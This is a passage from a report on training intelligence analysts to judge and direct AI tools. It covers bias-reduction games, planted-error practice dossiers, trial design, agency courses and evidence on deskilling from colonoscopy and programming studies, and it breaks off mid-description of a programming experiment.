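IARPA also paid for two computer games intended to reduce bias. In each, players investigate a mystery, such as a neighbour's disappearance, and make decisions on limited evidence. At the end of each level, the game shows players how biased their decisions were and gives them practice with feedback. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared these hour-long games with half-hour videos that explained the same biases but gave no feedback.

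The first game and video covered confirmation bias, blaming people's behaviour on their character rather than their circumstances, and believing oneself less biased than others. The second pair covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does. Participants took a test before the training, another straight afterwards, and a third online eight weeks later for the first pair or 12 weeks later for the second. Their bias scores fell by these amounts:

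| Training | Straight afterwards | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for a single session. But every participant was trained with either a game or a video, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. About a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up. The participants were recruited in Pittsburgh, and the tests measured bias rather than the accuracy of intelligence judgements.

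The first game's video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise the biases and tell them apart. Scores for that knowledge rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 with the video and from 36 to 59 with the game. Yet the game reduced biased decisions by more than twice as much. A quiz at the end of a course on automation bias could therefore mislead course planners about what analysts will do at their desks.

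Of these biases, anchoring matters most for overreliance. It fell by similar amounts after the game and the video, and was still lower after 12 weeks. None of the tests used advice from an AI, so it is an inference that the training would protect people from anchoring on an AI's estimate.

In Sellier (2019), business students played a game designed to reduce confirmation bias either before or after they worked on an unannounced case in one of their courses. Those who played it afterward served as the untrained group. The case asks whether to enter a car in a race. The story makes entering seem like the right choice, but the data on past engine failures show that the engine is almost certain to fail. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, the findings suggest that even one training session can improve professional decisions. Because the case was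 unannounced, this is better evidence than a test taken right after a lesson, when students know what is being tested.

### Teaching people how AI fails

The simplest training for work with AI is to tell people where it goes wrong. This is meant to correct the mistaken assumption, described in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), that a language model that can compose poems and answer intricate questions will not get simple arithmetic wrong.

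Earlier researchers tried to correct this by using software to group similar questions, find the groups on which a model often failed and describe what those questions had in common. They then taught these patterns to users. Stringham and colleagues investigated why this approach has not fully succeeded. Using the labels already attached to questions in two datasets, they found sizeable groups on which a model was prone to error, so there were patterns to teach. But the automatic methods for discovering such patterns gave mixed results, so users may have been studying poor descriptions of the model's faults.

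Stringham and colleagues also propose measuring whether people can use the patterns to predict when a model is likely to fail. Final accuracy alone is not enough to measure this, because it also depends on whether people can do the task themselves. An analyst may learn that an assistant is unreliable on dates and still be unable to find the right date.

Studies of broader AI literacy courses often measure something other than reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played a language model going through its training. They later rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, possibly because both activities discussed the technology's limits. The experiment tested whether AI could persuade participants, so it does not show whether the exercise would lead them to accept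 fewer wrong answers.

People who already know more about AI seem to be better at judging when to follow it, as Horowitz and Kahn found in the aircraft task. But they may also differ from others in many ways, and a short course might not reproduce the effect of years of programming.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that AI education should correct specific misconceptions, for example by showing people that a model's explanations can be inconsistent or unfaithful to how it reached its answer. They also want plain summaries of how well a model is likely to perform, since a score of 85 per cent on a technical benchmark means little to most users. These proposals are untested. For an analyst, a useful summary would cover the model's performance on the office's own work, such as how many of its 200 summaries of shipping reports gave a wrong date.

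### How a warning can leave accuracy unchanged

A course can affect how often people accept wrong output, how often they reject right output, and how accurate they are overall. The first can improve without any change in the last. Suppose an AI is right on 750 of 1,000 judgements. Untrained analysts keep 90 per cent of its right answers and correct 30 per cent of its wrong ones. One course simply warns analysts that AI makes mistakes, while another teaches them to tell which answers are likely to be wrong:

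| | No training | General warning | Better at spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers kept (of 750) | 675 | 645 | 675 |
| Right AI answers rejected | 75 | 105 | 75 |
| Wrong AI answers corrected (of 250) | 75 | 105 | 105 |
| Wrong AI answers left wrong | 175 | 145 | 145 |
| **Right final answers** | **750** | **750** | **780** |

Both courses cut the share of wrong answers that analysts let through from 70 to 58 per cent. But the warning course did not improve overall accuracy, because analysts corrected 30 more wrong answers and also changed 30 more right answers to wrong ones. An agency that measured only the wrong answers let through would judge both courses a success.

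Overturning right answers does more harm as the AI improves, as the break-even figures for reviewers showed. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the same warning would reduce the analysts' right answers from 870 to 838 in every 1,000.

A recent experiment on how to display AI advice shows how far the two measures can diverge. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people with an AI that combined more than one type of data and was right 75 per cent of the time. In the simplest display, they saw only its overall advice. In the fullest, they also saw what each type of data suggested, along with explanations:

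| | Overall advice only | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People did better with the fullest display because they agreed with the AI more often, not because they could better tell when it was wrong. Somebody who always copied the AI would have scored 75 per cent. The experiment did not test training, but a course that moved people's behaviour from the right-hand column to the left would cut the acceptance of wrong advice by about eight points and lower accuracy by about five.

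### Practice, teamwork and prompting

The results from the games suggest that practice with feedback should work better than a lecture on AI's faults. An agency could give analysts drafts with planted errors, have them mark what they would change, and then show them which errors they missed and where their changes made correct text worse.

If practice material contains a much higher share of errors than daily work, trainees can learn to reject answers that are usually right. Suppose a warning sign, such as a claim with no date, appears in 60 per cent of an assistant's wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. If half the practice answers are wrong, an answer with that sign is wrong 86 per cent of the time, and trainees will learn to reject it on sight. If only 5 per cent of answers are wrong in daily work, an answer with the same sign is wrong just 24 per cent of the time, so analysts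 who kept rejecting such answers would be mistaken in about three cases out of four. The sign is still a good reason to open the source document, so feedback should reward trainees for checking such answers and penalise them for rejecting sound ones.

Planted errors should also vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos, then had experts review it. The experts caught 29 per cent of two-point errors, 41 per cent of three-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. They expressed less agreement with the planted errors than with correct output, but they revised 21 per cent of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right, so their doubts had little effect on how often they changed a rating. These experts had not been trained for the task, so the figures are a baseline that a course would have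 to improve on. A course that used only glaring mistakes would leave out the smaller errors, which the experts missed more often.

Training for work with a machine teammate could also teach analysts to tell the system what they need, find out what it has searched and redirect it when it goes wrong. Higher trust after training would be a poor sign of success, because analysts might be following more of the system's bad advice as well as more of its good advice.

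Instruction in prompting also differs because it mainly aims to get better answers from the AI. Suppose it raises the AI's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, while analysts still keep 95 per cent of right answers and correct 30 per cent of wrong ones. Their own accuracy rises from 82 to 88.5 per cent. They accept half as many wrong answers, 70 in 1,000 instead of 140, because there are fewer to accept. They are no better at catching errors, so a test that gave everyone the same AI drafts would show no benefit from the course. To measure the whole effect, researchers would need to score analysts both on identical drafts and on answers they had obtained with their own prompts.

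A prompting course could also do harm if it taught people to get the answer they wanted. The prompt "Make the case that the tubes are for centrifuges" is clear and would probably produce a persuasive draft.

### When the tool changes

The effect of the forecasting course lasted about nine months, and much of the games' effect lasted two or three months. Both taught lessons about human reasoning, which new software does not change, but a lesson about a particular model may be out of date before analysts forget it. For example, if an assistant often confuses the order of events, analysts should learn to check its dates. If its successor gets them right, they may waste time on needless checks or, worse, overrule correct dates. Because the CIA is buying technology faster, a yearly course could easily describe a system that nobody still uses.

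Carrying a skill over to a new kind of task is difficult even for experts. Morewedge and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like untrained patients, change their preferences between the same treatments when the description gives the death rate instead of the survival rate. People often fail to recognise that a new problem has the same structure as one they have learned to solve.

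The games give some reason for optimism. The first one taught three forms of confirmation bias, but players were tested on six and improved on the untaught forms as well. Eight weeks later, there was no significant difference between the taught and untaught forms. This shows transfer between similar tests of reasoning, which is different from transfer between AI systems. As a precaution, an agency could teach general habits, such as tracing a claim to its source, separately from a short briefing on the current model's known faults. It could then replace the briefing with each new model, and analysts would know which part of their training was out of date.

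### A trial on analysts

Of the experiments described here, only those on competing hypotheses used people with professional experience of analysis, and they did not involve AI. A convincing trial would need serving analysts to work on old questions, whose answers are now known, with the kind of AI assistant their agency uses. Researchers would plant errors in some of the AI's answers, with about the same frequency and size as errors in real work. Using old questions would also prevent planted errors from reaching policymakers.

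A random half of the analysts would take the course, and the rest would take it after the trial, as Dhami and colleagues arranged. The agency would lose little, since everyone would eventually receive the training. A third group could spend the same time on an unrelated lesson, to test whether a break from work and attention from trainers are enough to change behaviour.

Researchers would test everyone before the course, shortly afterwards and at least three months later. The last test should be unannounced, as the racing case was. Half the analysts should take it with the old model and half with a new one, to distinguish forgetting from a failure to adapt to the new model. Each time, the researchers would report how often analysts accepted wrong output, how often they rejected right output, their overall accuracy and the time they took. They should also record who followed the taught procedure,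 because otherwise a poor result could mean that the procedure failed or that analysts didn't use it.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the British one. Suppose each analyst judges 40 questions and the AI is wrong on ten of them. The trial would need about 70 analysts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the invented warning's benefit, where analysts correct 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers instead of 30 per cent. It would need about 235 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the accompanying harm, where they keep 86 per cent of its right answers instead of 90 per cent. Both group sizes assume a correlation of 0.2 between one analyst's answers, and using scores from before the course would reduce them somewhat. A trial just large enough to show that a warning reduces overreliance could therefore easily fail to detect the harm that cancels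 the benefit. Few analytic offices could spare 470 people, but several agencies or allied countries could share one set of unclassified questions and combine their results.

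## What should analysts be taught?

Agencies have to choose a syllabus before anyone runs such a trial, because ICD 505 already requires them to prepare their staff for AI. The intelligence community's chief AI officer and its human capital officer, who deals with staffing, must identify foundational AI skills and, where appropriate, advanced ones for different roles. The head of each agency must then make sure its staff have them. The clause does not list the skills, set a course length or require a test.

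Other parts of ODNI's directive suggest the minimum analysts should be taught. Analysts expected to challenge a system's findings need to know how to check them. Agencies must also tell users how to give feedback on a system's performance and how to report concerns about privacy or bias. A course that covered only these rules might leave analysts unable to recognise a bad answer.

### Current and planned courses

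The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, has a course called GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT) for everyone who uses its AI or writes code for it. The course certifies those who take it. Its purpose is ethical and responsible use, which is only partly a matter of accuracy, so an analyst could follow every rule on responsible use and still accept a wrong label on a satellite photograph.

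NGA also requires every new hire to demonstrate ability in AI and data management as a condition of employment, and applies the same requirement to current employees, according to Edwards (2026) in *Michael Baker*. Nextgov/FCW's *Want to join NGA?* (2026) reports that the agency is rebuilding its workforce after the cuts of 2025 and giving existing staff new training. In May 2026 its director promised a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", which the agency was still finalising, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026).

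The Defense Department's plans cover more people but are less specific to analysis. It is making AI a "fundamental requirement" in the training of cybersecurity staff, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported in December that the department is also creating "very basic" AI training that personnel will have to take. A basic course for a whole department could usefully explain what a language model is and what people may type into it, but it is unlikely to teach an all-source analyst to notice that three reports have the same origin.

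### The analyst as an informed consumer

In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), George Ellison of the University of Lancashire's Centre for Intelligence Studies argues that baseline training for every all-source analyst should cover how to commission and judge AI output, but need not cover how to develop or operate the tools. He argues that leaving this work to technical colleagues is risky because some of them benefit from making AI seem more impressive than it is, and because their training often neglects what a tool is suitable for.

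Ellison would teach analysts to ask three sets of questions about any AI output:

- What kinds of question can the tool answer, and do they include the one the decision-maker needs answered?
- What data did the tool learn from, and how similar are they to the data in the present case?
- What does the output represent? It might be a description, an estimate, a way of sorting cases or evidence of a cause, and each supports different conclusions.

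His companion primer, *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026), supplies much of the course content. It explains that AI "predictions" are statistical estimates, which are useful only under certain conditions. The data must contain the relevant pattern and enough cases to reveal it, the analyst must know the subject well enough to interpret the pattern, and the pattern must also appear in comparable data. Even then, the estimates have five limitations. Suppose a model trained on old port inspections gives a ship a 70 per cent chance of carrying weapons parts:

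| Limitation of the estimate | What it could mean for the ship |
|---|---|
| It is more accurate for an average than for a single case | About 70 in 100 similar ships carry parts, but this one may not |
| It may not apply to the wider population | Inspectors mostly searched suspicious ships, so the figure is too high for ordinary ones |
| It does not reveal causes | Ships with a certain flag score highly, but the flag does not cause smuggling |
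| It rarely holds for the future if outside conditions change | New sanctions have moved the smugglers to another port |
| A correct prediction does not prove it right | Inspectors find parts on this ship, which could have happened by chance |

Ellison also divides AI output into two kinds. AI-facilitated output is work analysts could have done themselves, but more slowly, such as sorting reports by subject. AI-generated output is something they could not have worked out unaided, such as a pattern across millions of records. He thinks analysts need only modest training for AI-facilitated output, because they can do part of the work by hand and compare the results. He thinks they need much more for AI-generated output, because they have no work of their own to compare it with.

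Checking a sample is a good habit, but a course should also teach how little a small sample can show. Suppose an assistant labels 2,000 reports by subject, and an analyst checks 50 at random and finds no mistakes. If 6 per cent of the labels were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain no mistakes about one time in 20. The analyst therefore cannot confidently rule out 100 or so wrong labels.

Random samples are even worse at finding rare omissions. If a filter sets aside 10,000 reports and five of them matter, an analyst who reads 200 of them at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the five. Analysts would do better to search the rejected reports for evidence that would change the current judgement.

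The two categories help in deciding how to check an output, but are less helpful in deciding how much training analysts need. A summary counts as AI-facilitated because an analyst could have written it. But a language model's summary can contain an invented sentence, and an analyst with forty summaries to read will not compare each with the original. Much of the overreliance described earlier involved tasks that people could do themselves.

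Ellison also worries that people who grew up with digital technology may be less critical of AI output. The aircraft experiment offers some support for this, since people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice most readily, while those with the most background were better at choosing when to follow it. Everyday familiarity with chatbots is therefore a poor substitute for the understanding Ellison wants to teach, although he does not test in his essays whether teaching it makes analysts more accurate.

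### The analyst as a director of agents

If analysts have to direct AI systems, they may need training in that as well as in judging output. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, came out of workshops held with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Washington and Canberra. In one example, an analyst asks an AI agent to get more data on a foreign military facility. The agent identifies missing information, sends requests to the units that manage satellites and intercepts, and drafts cables to the embassy to guide human collectors. The agent may have wasted satellite time on the wrong building before the analyst has any output to judge.

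SCSP does not propose that every analyst build such systems. It recommends recruiting technical specialists, and giving analysts hands-on training with customised tools and time to experiment on unclassified networks. It hopes that analysts will, over time, take responsibility for the performance of their human-machine team, including the AI's contribution.

SCSP also says an ideal system would work "almost invisibly in the background" and fit into analysts' existing routines. This is convenient, but it conflicts with the aim of having analysts take ownership, because people cannot direct or challenge a system if they do not notice what it is doing.

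Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, wants the agencies to change how they think about intelligence as a whole. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, an article published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, he proposes six forms of "software-defined intelligence" and the investments and policy changes to bring them about. He warns that without change, the agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. If more of an agency's methods become software, analysts will have to describe those methods precisely enough for a machine to follow. An experienced analyst may know when a source sounds coached, for instance, but find it hard to write down how they can tell.

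The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that when decision-makers can get AI-generated insights on demand, intelligence agencies have to offer methodological rigour, which requires modernised tradecraft. This is closer to Ellison's position, although rigour is just as necessary in the instructions an analyst gives an agent.

The two approaches have more in common than the job titles suggest. Ellison separates the people who operate a tool from those who use its output, which makes sense when a data specialist runs a statistical model and sends the analyst the result. But an analyst who types a request into a chatbot is operating it, and the wording of the request affects the answer. An analyst can also direct an agent in ordinary English, without programming.

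### What the daily work requires

The choice of skills should depend on what analysts will do every day. The first four tasks below are ones the CIA plans to give its AI coworkers, and the fifth is work for an agent:

| What the AI does | What the analyst has to do | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts incoming reports | Say what matters and look for what the AI left out | Directing and judging |
| Flags a trend | Find out whether events have changed or only the reporting has | Judging |
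| Drafts a key judgement | Trace the claims and compare the draft with their own view | Judging |
| Compares a draft with the tradecraft standards | Know which standards the AI checks badly | Judging |
| Carries out a task of many steps | Set the goal, the limits and the points at which it must stop | Directing |

Analysts need to learn to judge AI output before they learn to direct AI agents, because every analyst will need to judge output as soon as AI coworkers arrive. But Government Executive reports that the CIA expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade, so teaching them to direct a team should not wait long.

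Every analyst should first learn to judge AI output and, soon afterwards, to direct a simple agent. Only a few need to write software, though each office would benefit from having someone who can. Directing an agent is also good practice in analysis, because the analyst has to state the question, which sources are acceptable, and what evidence would settle it.

For the military facility, a trainee might let the agent search existing reports and list what is missing, but require it to ask before sending a request to collectors. The trainee should then run the same instructions on an old case. If the agent requests photographs the agency already had, the instructions or its access to files need to change before anyone uses the agent on live work.

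### Training people and machines together

An analyst and an AI can each do well alone and still work badly together. The training chapter of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) begins with research on human teams. Team training develops members' knowledge, skills and attitudes and improves their performance. The Air Force Research Laboratory requested the study in 2021, according to Asiala and McCarthy in *TG of the Month*.

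The National Academies committee treated training as a subject for research, alongside trust, bias and the design of the AI, and set near-, mid- and far-term research objectives. Its study therefore contains no finished course that an agency could adopt. But the evidence from human teams is a good reason for analysts to practise with the assistant they will use and the colleagues they will work with, as well as taking a general class on AI.

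Suppose two analysts, an editor and an AI have to produce an assessment in a day. The first analyst assumes the AI checked the sources, the second assumes the first did, and the editor sees a footnote on every claim and assumes somebody did. Each of them might pass an individual test on checking sources. Only an exercise with the whole team would reveal that nobody had checked them. The team can prevent this by agreeing beforehand who will do it.

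An AI may repeat a mistake the morning after it is corrected in an exercise, whereas a human colleague will usually remember the correction. Developers have to build the correction into the system's instructions, training or software, and then test whether it worked. A later update could undo it, so the team should keep the exercise and run it again.

### Training over a career

The results on overreliance suggest that a single course at the start of a career is not enough. A programme could spread the training over several stages, although no trial has shown that this combination of stages works.

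In an entry course, new analysts would learn Ellison's three sets of questions, the use of base rates, and how to trace a claim to its source. They would do some of the work without AI, so that they have a basis for judging its answers. The agencies already require annual training in the tradecraft standards. That training would be a sensible place to teach the use of AI, because the standards already cover tracing claims and stating uncertainty.

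**Supervised practice.** For the first few months, a mentor would compare the analyst's first estimate, the AI's output and the final judgement to see what the analyst had added. Low-risk questions on an unclassified network would be a good place to begin.

Analysts should get a refresher when their AI model changes, because its common errors may change too. ICD 505 requires agencies to test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance. They must also give the community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously harm another agency's work. The clause does not require anyone to tell the analysts, but an agency could use the same tests and notice to prepare a short briefing. Suppose the old model gave a wrong date in 12 of 200 summaries and left out an important source in five. If the new model gives a wrong date in two of 200 and leaves out an important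 source in 15, analysts should spend less time checking dates and more time checking for missing sources.

**Reviewers.** Participants in the SCSP workshops expected that papers would need fewer layers of review if AI helped authors check their own sourcing and analysis. One warned that agencies would eventually have to rethink the role of first- and second-line supervisors. Removing reviewers before testing what they catch would be risky, especially if the same AI drafts and checks a paper. Reviewers who remain need training of their own. They should ask for the analyst's first estimate, open the sources for the claims on which the judgement depends, and, like the analysts, take tests with planted errors.

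Managers decide which work an AI does and how long analysts have to check it, so they need to understand the office's error rates. A manager who doubles the number of assessments because drafting is faster may leave analysts too little time to check them. SCSP warns against treating training as the answer to every adoption problem. Agencies in both countries have introduced new software with too little training, and analysts have developed "tool fatigue", but more training would not fix a badly designed tool.

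The workshops concluded that policymakers who read intelligence will also need training in generative AI, and that training them will probably be harder than training analysts. A policymaker who asks a chatbot about finished assessments may get an answer that no analyst has reviewed, even if every assessment behind it was sound. A briefer could use an example to explain the difference between such an answer and a reviewed assessment in a few minutes.

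SCSP wants leaders to reward analysts and units that quickly learn new AI tools, and to accept some risk and occasional failure. Such rewards may encourage people to use AI more, whether or not it helps. It would be better to reward well-documented decisions, including decisions to keep the AI's answer after checking it. If managers praise only the errors that analysts catch, some analysts will challenge sound answers to look careful.

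Scores from practice exercises should stay out of promotion decisions at first. Analysts who fear for their careers may avoid difficult cases or ask colleagues what the planted errors are, and trainers would then learn much less from the scores about what to teach.

### A practice dossier with planted errors

An invented exercise shows how such feedback could work. The trainer picks an old question with a known answer and changes the names. A foreign factory that made rocket motors closed two years ago, and the trainee must judge whether it had resumed production by 1 June. It had not, but the trainee does not know this.

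An AI assistant has written a dossier of 40 claims, each with a link to a folder of original reports. The trainer has altered four of the claims, on the assumption that the office's assistant gets about one claim in ten wrong. The trainer has also removed any mention of one important report but left the report in the folder:

| What the dossier says | What the originals say |
|---|---|
| Trucks returned to the factory in May | The photograph of the trucks dates from March |
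| The factory used to make 300 motors a year | It made 30 |
| Two independent newspapers report that it is rehiring | Both newspapers quote the same trade journal |
| The furnace is operating | A sensor found that the roof was warm |
| Nothing about electricity | The power company disconnected the factory in April |

The exercise has four steps:

1. **First estimate.** The trainee reads a page of background without the assistant. Four of ten similar factories had reopened after two years, so the trainee writes down 40 per cent and notes what evidence would change it.
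2. **Checking.** The trainee gets the dossier and has an hour to keep or correct each claim. A proper check takes about five minutes, which leaves time for about 12 of the 40 claims, so the trainee has to decide which ones matter.
3. **Revised estimate.** The trainee writes a new probability and lists the evidence behind the change.
4. **Feedback.** The trainer shows the originals beside every planted error the trainee missed and every sound claim the trainee wrongly changed.

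Experienced analysts have agreed beforehand how much each item should count. They judge a reopened factory to be twice as likely as a closed one to prompt an independent report of rehiring, three times as likely to have an operating furnace, and one-fifth as likely to have a disconnected power supply. They consider it only 1.25 times as likely to have a warm roof, because a roof could be warm for other reasons. The other claims are equally likely in both cases.

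The first estimate of 40 per cent means odds of two to three. Taking the dossier at face value, the trainee would multiply those odds by two for each newspaper and by three for the furnace:

(2/3) × 2 × 2 × 3 = 8, or a probability of 89%

After correcting the errors and finding the missing report, the trainee would count the rehiring once, replace the furnace with the warm roof and include the power supply:

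(2/3) × 2 × 1.25 × (1/5) = 1/3, or a probability of 25%

Three trainees might get these results:

| | Accepts everything | Checks what matters | Distrusts the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected (of 4) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sound claims kept (of 36) | 36 | 35 | 27 |
| Right claims at the end (of 40) | 36 | 38 | 31 |
| Found the missing report | no | yes | no |
| First estimate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
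| Revised estimate | 89% | 25% | 45% |
| Brier score of first estimate | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of revised estimate | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The trainee who checked what mattered did not catch the incorrect production figure, which had no bearing on the question, but found the missing report by searching the folder for signs that the factory was still idle. The distrustful trainee corrected every planted error but also rejected nine sound claims, including the one genuine report of rehiring, and ended with a worse estimate than before opening the dossier.

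The trainee who accepted everything ended with more correct claims than the distrustful trainee but had by far the worst estimate, because two of the errors and the missing report bore directly on the question. Trainers should therefore report the errors caught, the sound claims kept and the change in the estimate separately, because a combined score could hide the habit a trainee needs to change.

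A trainee who reasons poorly can also score well on a single case. If the factory had reopened, the trainee who accepted everything would have had the best Brier score, 0.01, and the one who checked what mattered would have had the worst, 0.56. The trainer should compare each estimate with the 25 per cent that the evidence supports, as well as with what happened.

Four planted errors are too few to judge a trainee's ability. A trainee who caught 30 of 40 errors across ten dossiers would have a catch rate of 75 per cent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The number of errors should vary between dossiers, and a few should contain none, so that trainees do not keep searching until they have found four.

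If most trainees miss the same error, the software may be at fault. For example, a link that opens a 60-page report at the first page makes a five-minute check take much longer. The trainer should tell the developers that trainees are missing the error, and they could make the link open at the right paragraph.

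## Do analysts lose skill when AI shares the work?

Training can give analysts a skill, but they keep it by using it, and working with AI will change what they do every day. Experienced analysts could lose skills through lack of practice, and beginners might never acquire them. Analysts in the same office could also drift towards the same view of a subject, even if each of them remained capable. No published study appears to have measured any of these harms in intelligence analysts. The nearest evidence comes from doctors, programmers and office workers, and it is stronger for beginners than for experts.

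### How each harm could happen

Decades ago, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes over routine cases and leaves the exceptions to experts, who are badly prepared for them because they no longer practise on the routine ones. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) applies her argument to today's AI. For example, reading a foreign ministry's dull statements every week prepares an analyst for the week when the wording changes.

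Beginners learn from dull reading. After a year of reading a general's speeches, an analyst may notice that he has stopped mentioning a treaty. A summary of his latest speech is unlikely to reveal this, because the speech doesn't mention the treaty. Drafting teaches beginners to check their evidence and reasoning. An analyst choosing between "shows" and "suggests" must go back to the report and decide how much it proves, and one who cannot finish a sentence beginning "therefore" has found a gap in the argument. If AI finishes the sentence, the beginner may never notice the gap.

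Research on memory partly supports this. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which summarising material and then writing about it helped people connect new knowledge with what they already knew. But they also cite evidence that people often summarise passively, and that when they do, they remember no more than if they had reread the text. Having beginners write summaries by hand therefore does not guarantee that they will learn.

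Analysts in the same office could come to hold similar views without any of them losing a skill. If ten analysts ask the same assistant how to approach a question, they may all start with the same two explanations and search for the same evidence. Testing each analyst separately would not reveal this similarity.

### Arguments from inside the profession

The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published an essay on these harms, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, by Debora Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University. Pfaff argues that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data, faster, and left the reasoning to them. Generative AI also proposes hypotheses and frames problems, which makes it a "co-author of analytic reasoning". It can influence a judgement long before anyone writes a conclusion, as a human colleague can, but it can do so at every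 stage and for every analyst in the building.

She expects beginners to have less back-and-forth with mentors, which is how they learn to understand problems and develop judgement. She also expects analysts to move towards the most common interpretation of events, although dissent is valuable by their standards.

Pfaff makes five recommendations:

- Label what AI contributed to a product and describe the prompts.
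- Reinforce or require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques.
- Use several AI models together with human judgement, so that analysts do not all reach the same answer.
- Teach analysts about AI's limits and how to evaluate its output.
- Keep audit logs and review cases in which AI contributed to a mistake.

These address convergence and unnoticed errors better than they address lost skill. None directly restores the exchange with mentors or requires analysts to practise without AI. Audits also come late, since an office may learn of a mistake only years after its analysts could no longer catch it.

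Pfaff also says that AI cannot think. Her main argument does not depend on this claim, since analysts would have even more reason to defer to a system that reasoned well.

In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, blames the working environment. He argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes it harder to sustain deep understanding or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Nobody intends this, and it rarely appears as an immediate error. He wants analysts to explicitly choose what he calls their "posture". An office could apply the idea by marking each paper as either a quick update or a considered judgement, and allowing more time for the second.

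In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they delegate both collecting information and making sense of it. An analyst who uses AI delegates part of that work again. This is safe only if the analyst can tell good work from bad, so expertise remains valuable even when AI does most of the drafting. An analyst who could not judge the AI's account would add little to it, and the policymaker might as well ask the AI directly.

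These essays offer arguments rather than measurements, but one of Pfaff's claims has some support from another profession. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) collected accounts from 13 junior software developers, 12 of whom had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement things because AI answered those questions. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. That may be a better use of a senior colleague's time, but mentors no longer hear the simple questions that can reveal when a beginner has misunderstood something larger.

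### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

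Chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.009), but the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have varied with the season or over time for other reasons.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which is easier to record than adenomas but a less well-tested measure of quality:

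| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Using AI | not part of the comparison | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from where it had started, but that doesn't rule out a loss of skill. By a rough calculation from the published margin of error, the experienced doctors' true rate after AI could have been as low as 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

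Timing may explain why the studies' results differ. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time researchers tested them, but the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to analysts, who will have an assistant every day and work without it only occasionally.

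Other colonoscopy studies are reassuring but weak. Pedersen and colleagues cite one in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, although the doctors may have improved during that time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees taught with AI did better in later examinations than those taught without it. They reviewed past records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

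### Programmers who learn with AI

Randomised evidence on beginners is better, though the experiments are short. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a software library none had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer, and all 52 could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

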